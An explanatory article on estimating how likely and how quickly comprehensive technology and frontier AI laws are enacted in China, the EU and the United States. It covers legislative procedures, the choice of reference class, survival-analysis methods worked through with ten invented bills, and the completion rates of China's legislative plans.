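# How long comprehensive technology laws take from agenda to enactment, and what that implies for frontier AI law

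## What agenda, introduction and enactment mean in China, the EU and the United States

Legislative forecasting means estimating whether and when a government will turn an announced intention into law. Forecasters usually start from the record of earlier laws, because an announcement alone gives little idea of how long drafting, bargaining and voting will take.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, told a press conference that the government would speed up basic and comprehensive legislation on artificial intelligence. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI statute. Wang's statement alone is not enough to estimate the probability of such a law by, say, the end of 2028. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) reports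 that the State Council, China's cabinet, had already announced in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that it would work toward an AI law.

A forecaster starts with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If a parliament took up 40 comparable bills and enacted 10 of them within three years, the base rate for enactment within three years is 25 percent. For a Chinese AI law, the reference class could be every new law in China's legislative plans since 1993, or only the laws on digital technology, and the choice can change the base rate substantially.

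A comprehensive technology law is a national or EU statute that sets general binding duties for a whole technology or digital sector. An example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which binds nearly every organisation that handles personal data. The definition excludes bans on a single harmful practice, subsidies for chip factories and executive orders. A frontier AI law is a statute that puts binding safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is one such law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

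The EU's AI Act of 2024 meets both definitions, since it covers AI across the economy and has a chapter on the most powerful general-purpose models. A Chinese statute might not, because Beijing could pass a broad AI law that supports the industry and regulates synthetic media but places no safety duty on frontier developers. Such a law would fulfil a forecast of "a Chinese AI law" but not a forecast of a Chinese frontier AI law.

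The agenda date is the day a government or legislature first publicly commits to making a law. Introduction is the day a formal text enters the legislature. Enactment is the day the text becomes law, which can be long before its duties apply.

### China

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, meets in full once a year and passes the basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. Its Standing Committee meets about every two months and passes other laws, which would normally include a technology law. A bill becomes law when a majority of either body adopts it and the President promulgates it. Promulgation is a formality, and the President has no veto, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature.

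The Standing Committee adopted its first five-year legislative plan in 1993 and its first annual plan in 2008, according to NPC Observer's archive. The current five-year plan, which NPC Observer has translated in full, came out on 7 September 2023 and covers the term ending in 2028. It has 130 numbered projects. Category I has 79 draft laws for which conditions are "relatively ripe", and their sponsors are to submit them during the term. Category II has 51, including a telecommunications law and a digital economy promotion law. Work on these should go ahead without delay, but they will reach the legislature only when conditions ripen. Category III has no numbered projects, but names about a dozen areas, including data ownership and internet governance, in which the Standing Committee wants more research before it decides on particular laws.

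Even Category I is a weaker commitment than it looks. For the previous term's plan, NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* described Category I as projects that the legislature should "in principle" complete within the term, but the current wording covers only submission. The plan is not binding, even though the Party's central leadership must approve it, and the Standing Committee adjusts it through annual plans. Counts of Category I projects can also mislead, because the list includes work that was already under way or finished. According to the plan's annotations, the legislature had already adopted 8 of the 79 projects when the plan came out, and sponsors had submitted another 14.

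The plan mentions AI in a paragraph at the end of Category I, not as a numbered item. That paragraph lets the Standing Committee schedule unlisted measures "at the appropriate time" to carry out Party policy on subjects including the healthy development of AI.

The annual plans are closer to a schedule. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) records that the committee's leaders approved the 2026 plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it the following April. They released it on 11 May, the same day as the State Council's plan, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). Huang Wei, an official of the Standing Committee's legislative office, said 15 bills were due for continued review that year and 19 for a first review, according to GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026).

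The State Council's annual plan covers the laws its ministries draft. *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, a translation by China IP Law Update, lists 14 draft laws to send to the Standing Committee, each with the responsible agencies, and another 28 in preparation. Neither group includes an AI law. In the preface, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, much as Wang did in November, and a catch-all item at the end allows for anything the Party leadership may assign. The Standing Committee was more cautious still in its March work report. It spoke of strengthening research on AI legislation, as China Daily reported in *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026), but in the same report it committed to making a law on cross-border corruption. Someone who had heard only the November announcement would probably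 overestimate an AI bill's progress.

Ministries write most Chinese bills. According to NPC Observer, the State Council has been responsible for roughly 50 to 60 percent of the projects in each five-year plan, because its agencies have the expertise and the staff. The agencies' own interests can also shape the drafts. For example, when the Ministry of Finance drafted an amendment to the Budget Law, it deleted the central bank's authority to manage the national treasury, which a later version restored after critics objected. Such disputes can delay a bill before or after it reaches the legislature. An AI law could face them because it would affect several agencies, though a committee of the legislature could take over the drafting. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows this for laws of a "comprehensive or fundamental nature".

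Under the same statute, a bill normally has three readings, each at a separate meeting of the Standing Committee, before a vote. At the first, members hear the sponsor's explanation and begin to discuss the text in groups. At the second, the Constitution and Law Committee, which revises all bills, reports on its changes and on the main issues. At the third, the committee reports the results of its review and members discuss the revised draft, which a majority of the full membership can then adopt. Two readings are enough if the parties broadly agree. One is enough in an emergency, or if the parties broadly agree and the bill is narrow or only amends a law. After a reading, the Standing Committee normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment.

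Most of the hard bargaining over a Chinese bill happens before its second reading. An unwritten norm requires the parties to have basically settled all the bill's issues by then, according to NPC Observer's *How Long Did It Take the 13th NPC to Pass a Law?* (2023). Bills that need extra readings tend to be very long, contested or affected by outside events. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 had a fourth reading because legislators disagreed about which online sellers should be exempt from business licences. The Standing Committee deliberated on the property law a record seven times before sending it to the full NPC, according to Wan's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026). Unfinished bills don't expire on a fixed date. If disagreement stalls a bill for two years, the Standing Committee's leaders may end its deliberation or let it continue.

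The law against cross-border corruption illustrates all three dates. In September 2023 it was listed as project no. 14 in Category I, with the State Supervision Commission, the anti-corruption agency, as drafter. It had its first reading at the Standing Committee's 24th session, which opened on 25 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Legislators adopted it on 6 November at the close of the next session, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), so it can have had only two readings. The process took a little over three years, of which the bill spent about ten weeks in the legislature.

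Some Chinese laws have no agenda date because the legislature need not disclose that a bill exists before passing it. NPC Observer cites the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 as a law passed in secret.

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, largely sets the legislative agenda because it has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. Each year it publishes a work programme of the initiatives it intends to propose. The programme is a political commitment, and items in it are often delayed or changed. It also lists the earlier proposals the Commission intends to withdraw, which in the 2025 programme included a directive on liability for harm from AI.

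In the EU, a law is introduced when the Commission adopts a proposal, a complete legal text that has passed internal review and usually follows a public consultation and an impact assessment. The proposal then usually goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must agree on the same text. In Parliament, a committee appoints one member as rapporteur to guide the proposal, votes on amendments and seeks a negotiating mandate from the full chamber. In the Council, national officials work through the articles until the governments reach a common position. The Council usually needs a qualified majority, which means 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

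Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in trilogues, informal three-way talks in which they trade amendments until they reach a compromise. The deal has no legal force until Parliament and the Council have each voted for it. The treaties provide for up to three readings, but most bargaining now takes place before the first one ends. *Adoption of OLP acts*, a page from Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that 86 percent of the files concluded under this procedure in the 2019–2024 term finished at first reading. Of the term's 415 files, 118 needed no trilogue, partly because the institutions used an urgent procedure more often.

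The presidents of Parliament and the Council sign the final text, which then appears in the EU's Official Journal. The AI Act was introduced when the Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it was signed on 13 June 2024, with most duties due to apply later. The process finished within one parliamentary term, but it could have run into the next. A Commission proposal survives a European election unless the Commission withdraws it, although a new Parliament may want to reopen the work.

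### The United States

The US Congress has no official legislative plan. The president can ask for legislation and party leaders can name priorities, but only members of the House or Senate can introduce bills, and any one of them can do so alone. Members introduce bills for many reasons besides hoping to pass them, such as to state a position, to please a constituency or to have a text ready when the subject gets attention.

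The bill goes to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and report it to the full chamber, or it may do nothing, which is enough to stop most bills. In the House, a reported bill can pass by simple majority once the leadership schedules it. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but a minority can prolong debate indefinitely (the filibuster). Ending debate takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes when every seat is filled. Special budget bills are exempt from this requirement, but Senate rules confine them to spending and revenue, so they are poorly suited to imposing safety duties on AI developers.

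Both chambers must pass identical text, so they often have to negotiate a second time, with each other. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Because floor time is scarce, sponsors often try to attach a measure to a must-pass bill that Congress passes almost every year, such as the defence authorisation. A measure can become law that way even if the bill that first contained it never left committee.

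Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. To continue after that, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill under a new number and start from the beginning. One proposal can therefore appear in the records as three or four failed bills before it passes.

### Comparing a listing, a proposal and a bill

A Category I listing means the Party leadership has approved a subject, often before anyone has published a text. A Commission proposal has a full text and the backing of the institution that controls the EU's agenda. An introduced US bill also has a full text, but it may have the support of just one legislator. The share of each that becomes law depends heavily on how much screening took place before that stage.

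A country's pass rate depends partly on how many ideas are screened out before publication. Suppose that in each of two countries people propose 100 technology laws and 10 are enacted. In one, the leadership picks 20 proposals and publishes only those. In the other, every proposal becomes a bill. The first country's pass rate is 50 percent and the second's is 10 percent, although both enacted 10 laws.

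Matching stages by their political backing gives a fairer comparison, if a rough one.

| Stage | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call for a law from members who do not control the agenda | Bill from 30 or more NPC deputies | Parliament's request for a Commission proposal | Most introduced bills |
| A place on the official agenda | Numbered project in a legislative plan | Item in the Commission work programme | No formal equivalent; party leaders' stated priorities come closest |
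| A text with the agenda-setters behind it | Bill at its first reading in the Standing Committee | Commission proposal | Bill that leaders have scheduled for a floor vote |

On this reading, the Chinese counterpart of an ordinary US bill is the deputies' bill, which rarely reaches a legislative plan. One such bill called for an AI law. According to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024), an NPC committee replied that it would study the subject and urge ministries to speed up drafting, so that an AI law might enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe". A forecaster who applied the pass rate of Category I projects to that bill would greatly overestimate its chance of enactment.

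How fast a country appears to legislate also depends on the starting point. China's cross-border corruption law took three years from listing to enactment but ten weeks from its first reading, so China can look slow or very fast. The count for a US bill starts at introduction, which leaves out any years its sponsors spent on drafting and on earlier versions that failed.

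## Choosing the bills and dates, and counting unfinished bills

Most of the work in estimating a base rate is deciding which bills to count and from what date. The safest order is to write the question, choose the reference class, set the start and end dates, list every case that fits whether or not it became law, and only then calculate. A forecaster who already knows the results can unknowingly bias the earlier decisions.

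### The question and the reference class

One possible question is whether the NPC or its Standing Committee will adopt a national AI statute by 31 December 2028. This wording specifies the body that must act, the act that counts and the deadline. No AI bill had reached the Standing Committee by December 2026, so the comparable cases are earlier laws at the stage when the government had promised them but not yet sent them to the legislature.

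The forecaster should choose the reference class before looking at outcomes. If four of six earlier digital bills passed, the rate is 67 percent. The forecaster might then decide that one of the two failures was a special case, perhaps because the ministry drafting the bill lost responsibility for the subject. Excluding that bill raises the rate to 80 percent. The exclusion may be reasonable, but few people would have looked as hard for a reason to exclude one of the successes.

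A written rule for which bills to include helps, provided it relies only on facts available at the start date. A rule that requires the final text to impose broad duties excludes every bill that failed before anyone published a text, which skews the sample toward bills that passed.

A broad class of laws supplies many cases, but most of them may be unlike the law being forecast. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, gathered nearly every proposal for binding EU legislation made from 1984 to 1994, 5,183 in all. More than two-thirds concerned agriculture or trade. The median time from the Commission's proposal to the Council's decision was 156 days. A forecaster who relied on that median when the AI Act was proposed in April 2021 would have expected the Act by late September, but it took 1,149 days.

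Procedure probably accounts for much of the gap. Parliament had a formal role in only 7 percent of those proposals, and Schulz and König estimated that such a role made a decision take nearly four times as long. That multiple may be unreliable, because Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, found serious methodological problems in all four studies that had applied this kind of analysis to EU decision speed. A forecaster can avoid relying on it by counting only laws made under the same procedure. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, did this for the procedure that produced the AI Act, using files from 1999 to 2024. The adopted files took 639 days on average, and the slowest tenth, where the AI Act would fall, took more than three years.

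There is also a case for narrowing the class by the breadth of the law. Hurka and Haag (2020) measured the complexity of 889 Commission proposals and found that it affected how long negotiations lasted. Whether a law is a directive or a regulation is a poor substitute for reading the proposal to judge its breadth. Schulz and König estimated that directives, which member states must write into national law, took 80 percent longer than regulations and decisions, but most regulations at that time made specific adjustments to existing rules. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation are also regulations, so sorting by legal form would group them with those narrower, faster laws.

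A narrow class may contain too few laws to give a reliable rate. If only six qualify, one unusual bill moves the rate by about 17 percentage points. Judging which laws are similar also leaves more room for the forecaster's own opinions. A broad class averages over changes of government, economic shocks and disputes between ministries, which can delay a technology law as well as a farm subsidy.

For most questions, the best starting point is the smallest class of bills with the same procedure, stage and approximate breadth as the law in question. The forecaster can then use a broader class to adjust an extreme result toward the usual rate. If the two classes give very different answers, the forecaster should be less confident than either class alone would suggest.

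### Start and end dates in the case of the EU AI Act

In the political guidelines she published on 16 July 2019, the day Parliament elected her Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. ITPro's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI* reported the promise when Parliament confirmed her team later that year. On 19 February 2020, within the 100 days, the Commission instead published a White Paper consulting on options for regulation. It proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The official record, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, lists the proposal under 22 April, apparently because the Commission put the text online a day after its date, as EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206 EU* (2021) shows.

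The Council reached its common position in December 2022, and Parliament voted for its own on 14 June 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, negotiators met in June, July, September, October and December 2023 and reached a deal on 9 December. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The text was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. About two-thirds of the time from proposal to signature had passed before both institutions had negotiating positions. The main bargaining ended with the deal, but signature took another six months.

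The table gives the length of the process in months, rounded, for three start dates and four end dates.

| Start date | Deal (9 December 2023) | Council approval (21 May 2024) | Signature (13 June 2024) | Entry into force (1 August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, 16 July 2019 | 53 | 58 | 59 | 61 |
| White Paper, 19 February 2020 | 46 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 32 | 37 | 38 | 39 |

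The pledge is the agenda date and the proposal is the introduction date. Counting from the pledge instead of the proposal adds 21 months, an increase of more than half. The White Paper, which came between them, is harder to classify because it discussed regulation without committing the Commission to a particular law.

The start date should match the stage that the law being forecast has reached. If a government has promised a law but published no text, the forecaster needs the time from promise to enactment in other cases. The AI Act took 38 months from published proposal to enactment, and adding 38 months to the date it was promised would give an enactment date almost two years too early.

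Early start dates can bias a sample toward laws that passed. The speech that began a successful law is easy to find because later accounts cite it, but promises that never became law leave little trace. A forecaster who works backward from enacted laws will therefore collect only the promises that governments kept. Measuring from the agenda date requires starting with a list that a government published at the time, such as a legislative plan or a Commission work programme, and following every item on it.

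The choice of end date matters less here, but it can still determine whether a forecast with a deadline is correct. Signature is a sensible end date for the EU, and Bressanelli and colleagues also use the month of signature. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* by PhilippSchoenegger (2021) resolved to 21 May 2024, the date of the Council's approval. A forecast that the Act would pass by 31 May would therefore have been correct on Metaculus, but incorrect if passing meant signature. The legal duties begin later still, and the EU has since postponed some of them.

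### Listing the failures

The list of cases should come from a record made when the bills started, since a search of the statute book finds only bills that passed. For example, a search of the EU's Official Journal for laws on AI finds the AI Act but not the abandoned AI liability directive.

The forecaster then classifies each bill as enacted, dropped or pending. Dropped bills include those that were withdrawn, finally defeated or formally expired. Inactive bills are harder to classify. Schulz and König point out that the Council could shelve a proposal by doing nothing, so some of the proposals still listed as pending had probably been abandoned. Yet the Council took 3,626 days, almost ten years, to decide a 1984 proposal on exemptions from value added tax. A forecaster might count inactive bills as pending, then repeat the calculation counting any bill with no action for three years as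 dropped, and report both results.

Bills that return under a new number, as they do in the US Congress, can be counted separately or as one proposal. *Unfinished business*, a study of Canadian government bills, counts each parliamentary session separately and reports that an average of 31 percent of government bills failed to pass when the government held a majority, and 49 percent when it did not. Counting this way is right for a question about the current session or the current US Congress. For a question with a deadline several years away, it is better to follow the proposal through all its versions and measure the time from the first one.

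Laws negotiated as a package provide less evidence than the same number of laws negotiated separately. The EU's "Six-Pack" on economic governance took 405 days, according to Bressanelli and colleagues, but its six laws came out of one crisis and largely one negotiation. Counting them as six independent cases would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Bills that were already under way when the records begin also need separate treatment. If a database starts in 1999, a bill from 1997 appears in it only if it was still pending then, so bills from 1997 that were adopted or dropped quickly are missing. Schulz and König left out bills that were already under way. Bressanelli and colleagues kept them but counted each one only from the age at which it entered the data, so a bill might join in its 19th month. Either treatment is acceptable, but counting these bills from month zero would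 make the process look slower than it was.

The more bills are still pending, the less certain the pass rate is. Before removing minor files, Bressanelli and colleagues counted 2,201 adopted files, 260 withdrawn or rejected, and 121 pending. If every pending file eventually failed, the pass rate would be 85 percent, and if every one passed, it would be 90 percent. The range is narrow because the data cover 25 years and few files remain open. A list of AI bills from the past three years would give a much wider range, so the forecaster would need a method for handling the open cases.

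### Why enacted laws give too short a time

The average time to enactment among laws already passed is usually too short, because it leaves out slow bills that are still pending. An average calculated in December 2026, for example, includes a bill introduced in December 2024 only if it passed within 24 months. A similar bill that needs 40 months would still be pending and would not be counted.

Epidemiologists call this right truncation. They faced it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they were estimating how long patients survived after their first symptoms. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of a sample of people who had died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March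 only if they died in less than five. The average time to death in such a sample is therefore too short, even if the disease doesn't change.

The error can be large. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, correcting for truncation raised the estimated incubation period by about a third, from 3.49 to 4.69 days. According to *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, the bias is worse when new cases are growing quickly, because a larger share of all cases is then recent. This is a particular danger for AI legislation because many bills are only a few years old.

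Keeping the pending bills in the calculation removes most of the problem. Their passage dates are unknown, but a bill still pending at 40 months needs more than 40 months to pass. Statisticians call such cases right-censored.

### Ten invented bills

This example uses ten invented bills. Five became law 18, 22, 24, 36 and 48 months after introduction. Sponsors dropped two others, at 30 and 60 months. The remaining three were still pending on the day of the count, when they were 12, 40 and 55 months old.

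The five enacted bills took 18, 22, 24, 36 and 48 months, with an average of 29.6 months and a median of 24. Five of the seven resolved bills passed, or 71 percent. The average time and the pass rate are both too optimistic as forecasts for a new bill of this kind.

A better estimate is the cumulative incidence, the share of bills enacted by a given age after allowing for dropped and pending bills. The standard way to calculate it is the Aalen–Johansen method. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) sets out the method in two steps for medical data, where death from something other than the disease under study is called a competing risk. For a bill, the competing risk is being dropped, since a dropped bill can no longer pass.

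The first step is to find the share of bills still unresolved at each age, counting both enactment and dropping as a resolution. The second is to take each month in which a bill passed and multiply that share by the fraction of the remaining bills that passed in the month. The products, added up, are the cumulative incidence:

Cumulative incidence by month *t* = sum, over each month up to *t*, of (share unresolved just before that month) × (bills enacted that month ÷ bills still under observation)

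| Month | Outcome | Bills under observation | Share unresolved just before | Added by enactment | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Pending | 10 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 18 | Enacted | 9 | 100% | 100% × 1/9 = 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 22 | Enacted | 8 | 88.9% | 88.9% × 1/8 = 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 24 | Enacted | 7 | 77.8% | 77.8% × 1/7 = 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 30 | Dropped | 6 | 66.7% | 0 | 33.3% |
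| 36 | Enacted | 5 | 55.6% | 55.6% × 1/5 = 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 40 | Pending | 4 | 44.4% | 0 | 44.4% |
| 48 | Enacted | 3 | 44.4% | 44.4% × 1/3 = 14.8% | 59.3% |
| 55 | Pending | 2 | 29.6% | 0 | 59.3% |
| 60 | Dropped | 1 | 29.6% | 0 | 59.3% |

The bill pending at 12 months leaves the calculation without changing the unresolved share, because nobody knows how it will end. Nine bills remain, so the first enactment adds one-ninth to the enacted share. The bill dropped at 30 months lowers the unresolved share from 66.7 to 55.6 percent without adding to the enacted share. Another pending bill leaves at 40 months, so three bills now represent the 44.4 percent still unresolved, and the enactment at 48 months adds more to the enacted share than each earlier one did.

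The cumulative incidence of enactment is 44 percent at 36 months and 59 percent at 48. It first passes 50 percent at month 48, twice the median time for the enacted bills. The 71 percent pass rate was too high because it left out the pending bills, which were mostly slow. Dividing the five enactments by all ten bills gives 50 percent, which is too low because it counts every pending bill as a failure.

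The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual tool for data with unfinished cases. At each enactment, it takes the fraction of remaining bills that did not pass, and it multiplies these fractions together. The method works well when enactment is the only possible outcome, but bills can also be dropped. Entering dropped bills as if they were pending overstates the share enacted. This calculation puts the share not enacted by month 48 at 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 36 percent, which implies that 64 percent passed.

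The excess comes from the bill dropped at 30 months. The Kaplan–Meier method treats this bill as if it could still pass, with the same prospects as the five that remained. Applying the method to dropped bills instead, with enacted bills counted as pending, gives 5/6 × 0/1 = 0 as the share of bills not dropped by month 60. Together, the two estimates imply that 64 percent of bills pass and 100 percent are dropped, which is impossible because no bill can be both.

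*Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* (Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues, 2012) found the same contradiction in the records of 383 patients. Over five years, Kaplan–Meier gave a 50 percent chance of dying on peritoneal dialysis, 59 percent of moving to another form of dialysis and 39 percent of a transplant, with 12 percent of patients remaining on the treatment. These figures add up to 160 percent. Estimates that allowed for competing outcomes added up to 100 percent.

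Kaplan–Meier can be defended as an estimate of a different quantity. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan–Meier result as the risk of an event if nothing else could happen first. For legislation, this would be the chance of enactment if sponsors never gave up. Even then, the estimate is accurate only if the dropped bills were as promising as the others. Beuscart and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption by simulating patients with identical survival times at two clinics, one of which also offered transplants. Kaplan–Meier gave a higher death rate at the clinic with transplants, because the patients who received them were healthier than average. Sponsors probably drop weak bills more often than strong ones, so Kaplan–Meier would also overstate the hypothetical pass rate.

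The Aalen–Johansen method assumes that pending bills have the same prospects as other bills of the same age. This is reasonable if they are unfinished only because the count was made too early, but less so if governments have recently turned to harder subjects or if some pending bills have effectively been abandoned. If the bill pending at 40 months had been abandoned then, the cumulative incidence at 48 months would fall from 59 to 56 percent.

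The last rows of the table also deserve little weight. A single bill represents nearly 30 percent of the total at month 60, and its failure determines the whole estimate. Beuscart and colleagues ended their curves when fewer than 10 percent of patients remained under observation. Even that cutoff is lenient for ten bills, and it would be better to report the result at 48 months and say that about 30 percent were unresolved.

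The same table can give the chance of enactment for a bill that is already partway through. Just after month 24, 66.7 percent of bills were still unresolved. Between then and month 48, the cumulative incidence rises from 33.3 to 59.3 percent, or 25.9 points when calculated from unrounded figures. A bill still pending just after month 24 therefore has a 39 percent chance of enactment by month 48 (25.9 ÷ 66.7). The 59 percent figure is too high for that bill because it includes bills enacted by month 24.

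### Small samples

Ten bills is a small sample, and a class of comprehensive technology bills may be even smaller. If all four bills in a class passed, the observed rate is 100 percent, but a fifth is not certain to pass. Likewise, an observed rate of zero does not mean that no bill in the class can ever pass.

A beta prior corrects for this by adding imaginary cases to the real ones. The estimated rate is (*a* + *s*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures, and *s* is the number of successes among *n* real cases. The simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one success and one failure. With four successes in four real cases, the estimated rate is 5/6, or 83 percent.

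A broader reference class can supply a more informative prior. Suppose 60 percent of all planned laws in a country pass, and a forecaster gives this rate as much weight as five cases from the narrower class. The prior is then equivalent to three successes and two failures. If all four technology laws in the narrower class passed, the estimate is (3 + 4) ÷ (5 + 4) = 7/9, or 78 percent. A 90 percent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 53 to 95 percent, so differences of a few percentage points between estimates deserve little argument.

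The weight given to the prior is a judgement. With a weight of two cases, the estimate would be 87 percent, and with a weight of twenty, it would be 67 percent. The ordinary laws deserve more weight the more closely they resemble the technology laws in procedure and political difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows how the same choice affects a forecast of human-level AI, which has never been built. If the initial chance is 1 in 100 per year, a hundred years without success lower it to 1 in 200 under a weak prior, but only to 1 in 110 under a prior ten times as strong. Laplace's rule can also give initial estimates that are far too high. Applied to years, it gives any new project a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten. For a law that a legislature has never passed, comparable laws are therefore a better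 basis for the prior than Laplace's rule.

The formula needs cases whose result at the chosen horizon is known. In the ten-bill example, nine bills have known results at 36 months, and four of them had passed, which matches the cumulative incidence of 44 percent. Laplace's rule gives 5/11, or 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from about 22 to 70 percent. The shortcut becomes less accurate at later horizons because it leaves out young bills that are unresolved but keeps those that passed quickly. At 48 months it gives 5/8, or 63 percent. When many bills are pending, the forecaster should calculate the cumulative incidence first and use the prior only to moderate it.

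### From a rate to a probability by a date

Published enactment rates often cover a different length of time from the one in question. If the chance of enactment is *p* in each period, the chance of enactment within *k* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A bill with a 15 percent chance each year has a 39 percent chance over three years (1 − 0.85³). Adding the annual chances gives 45 percent, which is too high because a bill that passes in the first year cannot pass again in the second.

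The calculation also works in reverse. If 60 percent of the laws in a five-year plan pass within the five years, the continuous rate is −ln(1 − 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.183 per year. The chance that a law passes within the first two years is then 1 − e^(−0.183 × 2), or 31 percent. Health economists use these two formulas to convert published disease rates, as in *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

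Both versions assume a constant rate, which is usually wrong for legislation. A bill has almost no chance of passing while a committee is still considering it and a high chance once the negotiators have agreed. Schulz and König tested and rejected the assumption for EU proposals. For regulations and decisions, the chance of a decision peaked about 45 days after the proposal and then fell toward zero. Events outside the legislature also affect the rate. *Negotiating under political uncertainty*, an analysis of more than 14,000 EU proposals, found that agreement was less likely when national elections were approaching.

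The ten invented bills show how large the error can be. Together they spent 345 months under observation, during which five passed and two were dropped. The constant rates are therefore 5/345 per month for enactment and 2/345 for dropping, and the formula has to allow for both:

Chance of enactment by month *t* = 5/7 × (1 − e^(−7*t*/345))

The formula gives a 15 percent chance of enactment within 12 months, although none of the ten bills passed before month 18. It gives a 44 percent chance within 48 months, compared with a cumulative incidence of 59 percent. It overstates the chance of enactment in the early months, when bills of this kind are still in committee, and understates it in the third and fourth years.

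A constant rate is still useful when a source reports only one total for a whole term or Congress. If the dates of individual bills are available, the forecaster should read the probability from the cumulative incidence at the relevant age.

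## China: how often planned laws pass, and how late

The Standing Committee publishes China's legislative plans before anyone knows which projects will become law, so a count based on the plans includes the projects that fail. Roughly half of the planned laws pass on time, and most of the delay usually comes before a bill's first reading.

### Truex's study of delay

Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton University, assembled a dataset of Chinese laws for *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2018) and checked whether each had passed in the period set by the legislative plans. According to the abstract, which NPC Observer published, 48 percent had not, and about 12 percent took more than ten years. Truex questioned the common belief that authoritarian governments legislate quickly because no opposition can block them.

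Five-year legislative plans began in 1993, so his data could come from at most five of them. The ten-year figure must come from the earlier plans, because a law first listed in 2013 could not have taken ten years by 2018.

If the planned period is a five-year term, the two figures also give a rough passage rate for late laws. Of every 100 planned laws, 52 pass in the first term, about 36 pass in the next five years, and 12 remain. A law that misses its first term would have a 75 percent chance (36 ÷ 48) of passing in the next five years, so a missed deadline is weak evidence that the government has given up. The 75 percent is too high if Truex's 12 percent counts only laws that eventually passed and so omits abandoned ones.

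Truex explains the delays with divisions within the ruling coalition and surges of public attention, which he calls citizen attention shocks. A ministry cannot vote a bill down, but it can withhold agreement while the State Council is trying to settle a draft. Public anger makes this resistance harder to sustain and gives the leadership a reason to impose a compromise.

His main case is the Food Safety Law of 2009. Several agencies shared responsibility for food, and each stood to gain or lose powers. Drafting began in 2004, after fake infant formula killed babies in Anhui province, but the bill did not have its first reading until December 2007, followed by a second in August 2008. The next month, news broke that dairy companies had sold milk contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, which made about 300,000 children ill. Legislators tightened the bill and passed it in February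 2009.

The scandal clearly changed the content of the law, but its effect on the timing is harder to judge. The bill had already gone through two readings when the news broke, and it went through two more afterwards. Without the scandal, a weaker version might have passed at about the same time.

Yang and colleagues studied the same law in a larger project on how bills change in the legislature, comparing the text of 133 bills with the laws that resulted between 2008 and 2023. Bills that drew more attention from the Party and the public tended to change more, while those with responsibility fragmented among agencies tended to change less. In the food safety case, they concluded that public concern weakened the ministries' interests and made consensus easier, which supports Truex's account. However, their sample contains only bills that passed, so it cannot show whether public attention makes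 a bill more likely to pass.

### Completion rates of the five-year plans

The 13th NPC's plan, which ran from 2018 to March 2023, had 69 projects in Category I (those closer to ready) and 47 in Category II. According to NPC Observer (2023), 17 of the Category I projects and 33 of the Category II projects were unfinished when the term ended, so the completion rates were 75 and 30 percent.

NPC Observer counts a project as completed once the legislature has reviewed it, so these figures are not pass rates. Fifteen bills were still pending when the term ended. If all 15 came from Category I, the legislature had enacted 37 of the 69 projects in that category, or 54 percent. If none did, it had enacted up to 75 percent. For the two categories together, the range is 44 to 57 percent, which includes Truex's figure of 52 percent for laws passed on time.

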